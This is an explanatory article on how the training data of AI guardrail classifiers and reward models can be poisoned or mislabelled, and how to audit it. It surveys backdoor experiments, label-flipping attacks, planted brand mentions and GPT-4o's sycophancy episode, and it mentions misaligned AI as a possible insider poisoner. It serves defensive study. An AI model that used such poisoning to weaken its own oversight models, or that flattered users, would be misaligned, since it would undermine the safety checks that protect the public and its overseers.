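# Corrupted Training Data in AI Safety Classifiers and How to Audit It

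## Safety classifiers, their training data and who can change it

Guardrail classifiers and reward models are both oversight models, meaning machine-learning models that evaluate the inputs or outputs of other AI systems. A guardrail classifier labels a prompt or response as allowed or disallowed under a safety policy, usually while a person is waiting for an answer. A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train another model. Both kinds are trained on labelled examples, often many thousands of them, and anyone who can add or alter examples has some influence over the resulting labels or scores. An auditor can check the examples before training, or start from a bad decision after training and look for the examples that caused it.

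### What happens after a wrong judgment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example of the distinction a guardrail classifier has to make. Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the classifier wrongly flags a student's question about why a reaction gives off heat, the student gets a refusal or, in a two-stage system, the question goes to a slower, more accurate classifier that may let it through. If the classifier wrongly passes a request for a nerve agent, the request reaches the chatbot, and only the chatbot's own training and any later monitoring can stop a harmful answer. The harm is at first limited to one exchange, but someone who finds a reliable gap can use it again.

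A reward model learns from preference pairs. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a paragraph that puts a battle in the wrong century. One response corrects the date, another praises the paragraph, and a labeller marks the correction as better. The two responses and the label form a preference pair. After learning from many such pairs, the reward model can score responses that no labeller has seen. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step, reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its responses score higher. A wrong score therefore changes the chatbot, and the change can affect conversations on unrelated subjects.

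OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more eager to please, to the point of validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had looked good in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users, but OpenAI began to withdraw it within days of its release. OpenAI reported no tampering, and ordinary users' clicks probably contributed to the change in the model's behavior.

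### Learning from labels and from comparisons

A guardrail classifier outputs a number $p$ between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that a text is disallowed. The label $y$ is 1 for disallowed and 0 for allowed. Training adjusts the model to make the cross-entropy loss small:

$$L = -[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

If the classifier gives a harmful request $p = 0.95$, the correct label produces a loss of about 0.05. If someone relabels that request as allowed, the loss rises to about 3.0, so training lowers $p$ for it and similar requests.

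In some designs, one label counts many times in the loss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that reads a chatbot's output as it appears and can stop it partway. Its training loss sums the cross-entropy at every token (a word or piece of a word), always measured against the label for the whole output, and adds a term for next-token prediction. A wrong label on a 500-token answer therefore enters the sum 500 times. After training, developers choose the threshold on $p$ for blocking an output. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set theirs so that an early version refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

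Reward models usually learn through the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. With $r$ for the score and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the loss on one preference pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Because only the differences matter, adding 100 to every score would have no effect.

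In the example of the battle placed in the wrong century, a half-trained reward model might score the correction 2 and the praise 0. With the right label, the difference is 2, $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the label is flipped, the difference becomes −2, $\sigma(-2)$ is about 0.12, and the loss rises to 2.13. For any pair, this increase equals the score gap. The training update also changes, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 0.12 under the right label and 0.88 under the wrong one. The flipped pair therefore shrinks the gap about seven times as strongly as the correct pair would have widened it. A flipped label has the strongest effect on pairs where the model was already confident and right. Experiments are needed to determine how many flipped labels cause lasting damage.

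### From the written policy to the training run

The data for a guardrail classifier often begin with a document. Sharma and colleagues call theirs a constitution. It is a list of rules in ordinary language that, for instance, permits explaining high-school chemistry and prohibits helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The developer's employees write and edit this list. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open guardrail classifier from the company Astroware AI, describes 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and a corpus of 1,259,451 records built from them, an average of roughly 430 records per subcategory. An employee who reworded one subcategory could change hundreds of examples without opening any of them.

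Language models then write the examples. In the pipeline of Sharma and colleagues, a model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes queries for each category of the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers. A second model filters out accidental refusals. Further steps translate and paraphrase the texts and add known jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The employees who write the generation prompts and the filtering code can change the data at this stage. The generating model and whoever built it can also change the data, because nobody has to read each example.

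*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated process for updating a commercial guardrail. At Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, three models from outside developers (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1) write about 4,000 samples for each update. An AI agent checks whether the labels are right and sends bad records back. People step in only to confirm that a new threat is real and to take over when the system cannot deal with it. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. The hours saved include most of those in which a person might have noticed an odd example.

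When humans label the data, they are often contractors. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a dataset labelled by an outside data company with 20 to 30 long-term annotators. The researchers reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations and sent back work with high error rates. This kind of check catches careless labelling, but a few wrong labels in an otherwise good batch would probably pass. Contractors also supply raw text. Sharma and colleagues took their pool of harmless examples from outside contractors rather than from customers' conversations. For reward models, the labeller may be a human annotator, a domain expert, another AI model or a program that verifies answers.

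Many developers also use data that others have published. *GLiGuard* (2026) used the human labels of a public dataset, WildGuardTrain, without modification, and had GPT-4.1 add finer categories to the unsafe items. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the games company Roblox combined public safety datasets with synthetic data for its guardrail and kept each dataset's own labels. Reward models also depend on public data; the one in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) was trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public collection of preference pairs. In all these cases, the dataset's publisher and anyone whose contributions the publisher accepted can change what the developer's model learns. The US standards institute NIST (2025) warns that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers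 train on.

After release, users begin to influence the training data. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) commits the company to gathering feedback on wrongly blocked requests and using it to refine its classifiers. Sangfor learns from customers about requests its guardrail missed, such as requests for help with gambling in a bank's traffic. Users at OpenAI contribute through the thumbs-up clicks. None of these users needs access to the company's systems, though an employee may handle a complaint before it reaches the training set.

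Attackers also contribute training data, since developers collect real misuse attempts to help block later ones. Anthropic monitors public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, pays outside researchers to report them, and looks for others in its own traffic. A language model can then write many variations on an observed attack for the classifier to train on, with the aim of fixing the weakness within days or weeks. This is sensible because new jailbreaks appear constantly and a classifier that isn't updated will miss them, but it also means that one prompt from an unknown outsider can lead to many training records.

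Some detectors are retrained on new data labeled with their own predictions. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested this regularly repeated retraining and found that it did not corrupt the detector, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up. That result concerns natural drift, however, and people have deliberately tried to mislead older systems that updated themselves continually. NIST lists large-scale attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter and an incident at VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, in which submitted files caused a ransomware family to be misclassified.

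Finally, someone merges these sources into one training set and starts the training run. At this point, an employee or AI agent with write access can alter any record, whatever its source. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) say the culprit could be a human insider or a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend), and suggest that companies restrict access to the data. Outsiders can rarely tell how many people have such access. Sharma and colleagues, for example, leave out some details of their pipeline for security reasons.

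### Noise, poisoning and backdoors

Safety data contain a lot of label noise, meaning wrong labels that come from honest error or disagreement rather than an attack. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 prompts from the public WildGuardMix dataset, chosen because a classifier was unsure about them. The new labels matched the old ones for 72% of the prompts. The mismatch in the full dataset is presumably smaller, since these prompts were selected for difficulty. The annotators also agreed only moderately with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. AI labellers disagree too. On the public BeaverTails dataset, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the language models it compared gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples.

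Preference pairs are even less reliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that a labeller may reward a confident but wrong answer.

A poisoned example, by contrast, is one that someone deliberately added or altered to change what the model learns. The record may not show that intent, since a tired contractor and a saboteur who flip the same preference pair leave identical data. Clustering is not a reliable sign of sabotage either, because honest mistakes also cluster. Ferrao and colleagues found the disagreements concentrated among adversarial prompts. A poisoned example can also have a correct label. In what NIST calls "clean-label" poisoning, the adversary controls the examples but not the labels, so checking only the labels would miss them.

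The resulting faults also differ in breadth. A general loss of accuracy affects all sorts of inputs and tends to show up in the usual performance tests, but a narrow fault is easier to miss. Suppose a test set of 10,000 prompts includes 20 harmful requests about counterfeit medicines, and a classifier that used to catch them all now misses every one. Its overall accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to put down to chance. A tester who thinks to try requests about counterfeit medicines will still find the fault.

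A backdoor is harder to find because it is not tied to a particular subject. It is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature that the attacker chose and that ordinary users have little reason to type. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the measured accuracy may not change at all.

### Measuring errors and tracing them to examples

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. The smaller HaloGuard model averages a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5% on seven benchmarks. Anthropic reports that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use, but that system covers a much narrower range of harms and everyday traffic contains few borderline cases, so its figure isn't comparable with HaloGuard's. Developers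 can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls a "safety margin", which blocks some harmless cybersecurity requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

Test labels can also be wrong. The HaloGuard team re-examined their classifier's apparent misses and concluded that most were mislabelled benchmark items. They were judging their own product, but the finding is consistent with disagreement among annotators elsewhere.

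An audit of training data also has false positives, which are clean examples it flags, and false negatives, which are corrupted examples it misses. Many audits rely on a trusted set, a small collection of examples whose labels somebody has carefully verified.

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given model behaviour. The auditor first picks a behaviour measure, a number that represents the behaviour, such as a loss or an answer's score. An influence function then estimates, without retraining, how that number would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. A retraining test is slower but more direct, because the auditor trains the model again without the suspected examples and checks whether the fault disappears.

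Attribution methods usually rank training examples from most to least suspicious, and researchers grade the ranking with two scores, AUC and AUPRC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC runs from 0 to 1 and falls when most of the flagged examples are clean. With 50 corrupted examples among 50,000, guessing gives an AUPRC of about 0.001, and a method with a good AUC can still rank thousands of clean examples above those 50.

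## How much harm a few corrupted examples do

Fifty corrupted examples in a dataset of 50,000 (0.1%) usually do little to a classifier's overall quality, which depends on the share of bad data. A backdoor seems to depend more on the number of bad examples, and in some experiments fewer than 50 were enough to create one.

### Count and share

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of the training data that an attacker would have to control. This makes attacks on large models seem difficult, because even a small percentage of their data is a lot of text. A tenth of a percent of a 260-billion-token dataset is 260 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 novels. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the dataset grows.

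The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and three runs of every combination made 72 models in all. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger, a fault that is harmless and easy to measure. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text, which is high when text is hard to predict, with and without the trigger. They took a rise of more than 50 as a sign that the backdoor worked.

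The backdoor did not work with 100 corrupted documents, but 250 were enough at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The damage was similar in both, although the corrupted share was about 20 times smaller for the larger model.

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, which is closer to how they usually build guardrail classifiers and reward models. The researchers varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and again found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A likely reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. In a separate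 experiment, though, a backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers kept training the model on clean text alone.

If the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor stays fixed as a dataset grows, collecting more data doesn't make the dataset safer. Suppose that number is 32. In a dataset of 8,000, a reviewer who reads 500 random records will find two of them on average. In a dataset of 33,000, the same reviewer will find an average of about 0.5, and more often than not will find none. A larger dataset also tends to have more contributors, any of whom could supply the 32 examples.

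Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples associated with answering in German. Trained on these alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, it answered in German on 72% of prompts that contained the trigger and on none that didn't. Neither longer training on the poisoned examples alone nor adding unrelated clean data had this effect.

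The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model can associate the behaviour with either. The clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger. They put this into a simple regression model in which $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ the similarity of the two tasks, from 0 to 1. The model learns a fraction $L$ of the behaviour:

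$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ stand for how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples, $L$ stays below 0.07 however much clean data there is. The experiments also showed a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 among 100,000 clean ones for the 8-billion-parameter model and a few thousand in a smaller dataset for another small model.

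The formula doesn't explain every result. The other model, for instance, learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which clean data weakened the poisoning, so the fixed count is common but not universal. Auditing is difficult in practice because a batch of data can look harmless when someone trains a test model on it alone, yet still produce a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training set.

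Without a trigger, the share matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a growing share $\varepsilon$ of corrupted material and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants (this $a$ is unrelated to the one above), and both changed with model size and training time. If the same amount of bad text is in a dataset ten times as large, $\varepsilon$ falls tenfold and the damage falls by a factor of $10^a$. More clean data therefore helps against careless data collection, but it does not reliably protect against a backdoor.

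### Guardrail classifiers

Bowers and colleagues tested whether the fixed count also holds for guardrail classifiers. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to recognise requests related to biological harm, using training sets of roughly 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples. At all three sizes, about 32 poisoned examples were enough to make the classifier miss nearly every harmful input that contained the trigger. That is 0.4% of the smallest set and 0.1% of the largest.

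They got a similar result with the training data of an internal Anthropic classifier. A classifier trained on it with 32 poisoned examples missed 67 of 100 harmful test inputs, and one trained with 128 missed all 100. Each figure comes from a single training run, so another run with 32 examples might give a noticeably different number.

Developers normally judge such a classifier by how many known jailbreaks get past it. On these robustness tests, the poisoned versions of the internal classifier did about as well as the clean one. Some of the poisoned 8-billion-parameter classifiers did clearly worse, so the tests can reveal poisoning, but not reliably. Bowers and colleagues used fixed sets of jailbreaks, and a human tester who adapts an attack to the classifier's responses might notice a weakness that a fixed set misses. They also tried only one style of trigger, and a different style might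 require more or fewer examples.

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied the regular updates that keep a classifier current with new jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 4, Meta's open 12-billion-parameter guardrail classifier, on 6,000 examples, of which at most 1% (about 60) were corrupted. In some experiments the updated classifier raised false alarms on a large scale, and in others it missed attacks.

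In the false-alarm experiments, the corrupted classifier flagged up to 100% of harmless prompts of a chosen kind, while a classifier with a clean update flagged almost none. The researchers also targeted five academic subjects, one at a time. On average, the corrupted classifier flagged 77.8% of harmless questions in the targeted subject, ranging from 47% for high-school biology to 98% for professional law, and 4.7% in the other subjects. In the experiments on missed attacks, the corrupted classifier let through up to 96% of harmful inputs when the trigger was present.

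Users complain about false alarms, and a developer whose classifier suddenly blocks law students might respond by raising the threshold for blocking, which would let more harmful requests through. Huang and colleagues tested only one size of update set, so their results don't show whether a set ten times as large would need 60 corrupted examples or 600.

### Reward models

The first experiments on reward models came earlier, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), which corrupted between 0.5% and 10% of the preference pairs in a public Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. Accuracy was the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer response higher. With 0.5% of the pairs corrupted, or 212 pairs, a 7-billion-parameter reward model was 74.5% accurate on ordinary test pairs, slightly above the 73.1% of a clean model. When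 the prompts contained the trigger, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 42.5%, so the model scored the harmful response higher more often than not. A 13-billion-parameter reward model did no better. Corrupting 5% of the pairs lowered accuracy on prompts with the trigger further, to 28.2%, but corrupting 10% made almost no additional difference.

The chatbot trained with this reward model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model itself. It began to give harmful answers to triggered prompts only when about 5% of the pairs (about 2,100) were corrupted, ten times as many as for the reward model. Corrupting 3% was enough if the researchers trained the chatbot for a second pass or limited the corruption to one harmful topic. The chatbot stayed as safe as before on prompts without the trigger.

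Corrupted preferences can also change a chatbot without any trigger. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped a carefully chosen 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to make a chatbot wordier, which costs money where customers pay by the token. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, but the average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. The corrupted chatbot gave a longer answer than the clean one to 73% of test prompts, compared with 57% when the researchers chose the labels less carefully. The less careful flips also made 13.7% of answers harmful, compared with 9.9% after the careful flips and 7.4% for the clean chatbot. Choosing the labels carefully therefore lengthened more answers while doing less of the damage that a safety test would detect.

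Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a chatbot mention a particular company or group favourably or unfavourably. They added corrupted preference pairs equal to 1% of one public dataset and 4.6% of another. Reward models trained on the corrupted data averaged 72.7% and 71.8% accuracy on clean pairs, practically the same as without the corruption. Yet in 80% to 95% of comparisons, they scored responses with the planted content higher than the ones people had originally preferred.

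The researchers then trained chatbots in rounds. In each round, the chatbot wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the chatbot was trained on the chosen answers. The planted content generally became more common from round to round. By the third round, 18 of 24 chatbots showed a rising trend and produced it in at least 10% of their answers. Favourable mentions spread most easily, in some cases to more than 95% of answers, while five of the twelve attempts at unfavourable mentions ended at 3% or less. People would soon notice a chatbot that praised a soft drink in nearly every answer, so chatbots that produce the planted content at intermediate rates are probably more worrying.

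More recent experiments suggest that the harm depends heavily on which labels are wrong. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs. When they flipped 0.5% of the labels, chosen for their importance to safety, a 1-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 83.1. When they flipped 5% this way, it fell to 71.8, while the general chat score held steady. When they flipped a random 5% instead, the safety score was 92.8, but the chat score fell from 89.4 to 84.1. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Honest labelling errors are presumably more like the random flips, although they aren't evenly spread. Unlike a backdoor, the damage from targeted flips would show up in an ordinary safety benchmark, but a developer who tested only chat quality would miss it.

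*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives what appears to be the first theoretical analysis of the fewest labels an attacker must flip to steer a reward model towards a chosen target. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites two related results. Nika and colleagues proved in 2025 that an attacker who adds new preference pairs may need a large number of them, and Yang and colleagues showed in 2026 that flipping a small, well-chosen subset of existing labels can be enough. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of access.

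### Why the reward model gives way first

Rando and Tramèr found that 212 corrupted pairs were enough to mislead the reward model, but misleading the chatbot trained with it took about 2,100. This is partly because a label acts directly on the reward model. In the earlier example of the misdated battle, the slopes of the loss under the right and the flipped label had opposite signs and sizes of 0.12 and 0.88. The two sizes add up to 1 whatever the score gap is, so flipping a label changes the push on the gap by the same amount however well the reward model has already learned the pair.

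No such calculation works for the chatbot. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that an error in the reward model reaches the chatbot only through a separate training stage. Its effect depends on the training algorithm, the kind of model being trained, and the penalty that developers usually apply to keep the chatbot close to its starting version.

The effect on the chatbot also depends on how often the trigger appears in that second stage. Rando and Tramèr assumed that developers use the same prompts for both stages, so if 0.5% of the pairs are corrupted, about 5 in every 1,000 of the chatbot's training prompts contain the trigger. The reward model scores the harmful response higher in 57.5% of triggered test pairs and the safer one higher in 42.5%, which over 5 prompts gives the harmful response a lead of less than one prompt. With 5% corrupted, 50 prompts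 contain the trigger and the split is about 72% to 28%, a lead of about 22 prompts. Ten times as many corrupted pairs therefore produce nearly 30 times the lead. This calculation is rough, because the chatbot's own answers will differ from the test pairs, but it shows why a small corruption can affect the reward model and still have little effect on the chatbot.

The reward model also can't reward an answer that the chatbot never writes. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, the corruption took hold whenever the chatbot produced the planted content more than 5.3% of the time before the rounds began. The corruption almost never took hold unless the reward model preferred that content in at least 82.8% of comparisons. The researchers also had a clean reward model rank the corrupted chatbots' answers, and it seldom picked the planted content until most of the answers contained it. They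 suggest taking the data for the reward model and for the chatbot's initial training from different sources. The thresholds come from a single chatbot with 11 billion parameters and may not carry over to others.

Human annotators often disagree. Rando and Tramèr also hypothesize that a training method that copes with this ordinary label noise may resist a small amount of deliberate corruption.

It remains unclear whether corrupting the chatbot requires a 5% share of corrupted pairs or a count of about 2,100. Rando and Tramèr lean towards the share, because two passes at 3% worked less well than one pass at 5%, even though the chatbot saw more corrupted prompts in total. But they used one dataset and, unlike Souly and colleagues, who studied other kinds of training, did not vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of corrupted pairs fixed. In either case, a chatbot passing its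 tests is poor evidence that its reward model is sound, because the same reward model could do more damage in a longer training run.

### From experiments to deployed systems

No confirmed case of someone poisoning a deployed guardrail classifier or reward model appears to be public, though outsiders would have little chance of noticing a backdoor. The evidence therefore comes from experiments, most of which used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading chatbots. The researchers also chose the triggers and knew what to test for, so their miss rates measure the damage once corrupted examples are in the training set and give little indication of how likely an attacker is to get them there. Rando and Tramèr, for instance, assumed that nobody checks the labels. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety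 training that follows.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the closest example outside the laboratory of feedback data shifting a reward signal, though no attacker was involved. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another day.

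Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead because its small trial had gone well. OpenAI judges such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the update had added to the training. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, those clicks would both train the model to be more agreeable and make it look better in the trial.

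This could happen without any mislabeling. Each click may have accurately recorded what a user liked, so a search for wrong labels would have found nothing to correct. It is uncertain how much of the change the clicks caused, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish a separate estimate for each. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, thought it was risky to train on the clicks at all. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Lowe noted that this was the first time the company had added a reward based on them and wrote, "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong."

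## Checking records, samples and labels before training

About 32 corrupted examples were enough to create a backdoor in a guardrail classifier trained on 33,000, so an audit before training has to be able to find or keep out a very small number of corrupted records. The checks that take the least work look only at where the records came from and who has changed them. Reading a random sample takes staff time, relabelling the whole dataset takes far more, and some statistical filters require training a model first.

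### Records of sources and changes

An inventory lists every source of training data, with its supplier, date, version and number of records. If a record in the final training set matches no entry, somebody added it outside the normal process. The auditor can find this problem without reviewing any labels. An inventory can't show whether someone altered a listed record later, so developers also need other checks.

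| Check | What it stops or exposes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of sources | Records that nobody can trace to a supplier | Bad records from a listed supplier |
| Cryptographic hashes | Changes to a file after someone approved it | Anything already wrong at approval |
| Version history | Edits to the written policy, the generation prompts, the filtering code or the data | An edit that looks reasonable |
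| Named author for each change | Anonymous changes by employees or AI agents | Someone using a colleague's account |
| Second reviewer | A change that one insider makes alone | Two insiders working together, or a reviewer who approves without reading |
| Restricted write access | Changes by most employees and agents | Changes by the few who keep access |

Most of these checks concern people and AI agents inside the company. They do little about a contractor who mislabels conversations, a public dataset that was already corrupt when the developer downloaded it, or a misleading user report, because these records arrive by the normal route. The auditor can still use the inventory to find the records from the least trusted sources and read those first.

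A version history is most useful when one edit affects many records, such as when someone rewords a policy subcategory that a model uses to generate hundreds of examples. A reviewer can judge the reworded sentence in a minute, but someone who sees only the finished records would have to notice a pattern across them.

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The developer computes the hash when someone approves the data, stores it where people with write access to the data can't change it, and computes it again just before training to check that the two match. The hash has to cover each text together with its label, because otherwise someone could flip a label without changing the hash.

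Publishers of large image datasets often distribute a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images themselves, for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright. Each user then downloads the images, sometimes years later, and may get something different from what the publisher saw. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that for $60 someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) and COYO-700M. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, the resulting model misclassified the image they had chosen 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had done this in practice and found none.

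Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of ten datasets about the problem, and six of the datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of the images. A user who checks the hashes can discard every image that has changed, but this can also remove harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, though most had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. A guardrail developer can avoid this loss by keeping a copy of the text it first approved.

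Hashes also don't help if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but almost none of the third-party download scripts checked them. Even checking a hash doesn't show whether the publisher was honest or the original data were sound.

Carlini and colleagues suggest delaying the release of snapshots of data that outsiders can edit. Wikipedia's moderators reverse many malicious edits quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do so preserves the edits. Holding each snapshot for a day instead of five minutes, and applying the moderators' corrections before release, would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A guardrail developer could hold back new user reports and jailbreak samples in the same way. But Sangfor's guardrail updates take 16 to 24 hours, and a day's delay would roughly double that time.

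Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, proposes tracking all training data in a tamper-proof way, so that nobody can insert a record without leaving a trace. An AI company could also keep the data for auditors to use after training. According to the note, leading AI companies probably depend on audits of the finished model at present. The note is mainly about hidden loyalties in far more capable AI systems, but it also considers a password that would get a model past classifier guardrails. It also suggests keeping the details of data filters secret within the company, because an attacker who can test data against a filter may eventually find some that passes.

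### Reading a random sample

Suppose that 32 of 33,000 examples are bad and that a reviewer recognises a bad example on sight. If the reviewer reads $n$ records chosen at random from $N$, each bad example has a chance of $1 - n/N$ of staying out of the sample. With $k$ bad examples, the chance that the sample contains at least one is very nearly

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{k}$$

For a sample of 500, this is $1 - 0.9848^{32}$, or about 39%. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer must read about 2,950 records, which is 9% of the dataset. At a minute per record, that takes 49 hours, whereas Sangfor's staff spend about two hours on an entire update.

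Finding nothing in a sample is weak evidence that the dataset is sound. If a reviewer reads 500 records and finds no bad ones, the usual statistical bound is that fewer than 0.6% of all records are bad, with 95% confidence. In a dataset of 33,000 records, that still allows almost 200 bad ones, six times as many as the backdoor needed.

Reviewers will also miss some of the bad examples they read. If they notice only a fraction $d$ of them, $n/N$ in the formula becomes $dn/N$. With $d = 0.5$, a sample of 500 records reveals a bad example only 22% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one requires about 5,900 records. With $d = 0.1$, a 95% chance requires about 29,500, nearly the whole dataset. Some poisoned examples have correct labels, and for those $d$ may be close to zero however careful the reviewers are.

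Good records can greatly reduce the number of examples a reviewer needs to sample. Suppose hashes show that 29,000 of the 33,000 examples are identical to a version that passed an earlier audit. If that audit was sound, any bad examples must be among the 4,000 new ones. If 32 of those are bad, the reviewer needs to read only about 360 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Sampling can reveal that something is wrong, but it doesn't clean the dataset. A sample of 2,950 contains about three of the 32 bad examples on average and leaves the other 29 in place. An auditor who finds one still has to search the rest of the dataset, perhaps starting with records from the same source or author. The auditor also has to recognise that this wrong label matters, among the many wrong labels in safety data.

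### Relabelling by models and people

A more thorough check is to relabel the records and compare the new labels with the existing ones. Relabeling a large dataset by hand is slow, so developers usually have language models make a first pass and ask people to settle the disagreements.

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, built a system in which language models debate whether a chatbot's response breaks a written policy. Two models are given relevant passages of the policy and argue opposite sides, and a third gives the verdict. The researchers used this system to check the labels in several publicly available safety datasets. Where the verdict differed from a label, three people reviewed the item, and the researchers changed the label only if all three agreed with the verdict. They changed 14.67% of the labels from BeaverTails and 14.44% of those from ToxicChat, a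 dataset of real conversations with chatbots.

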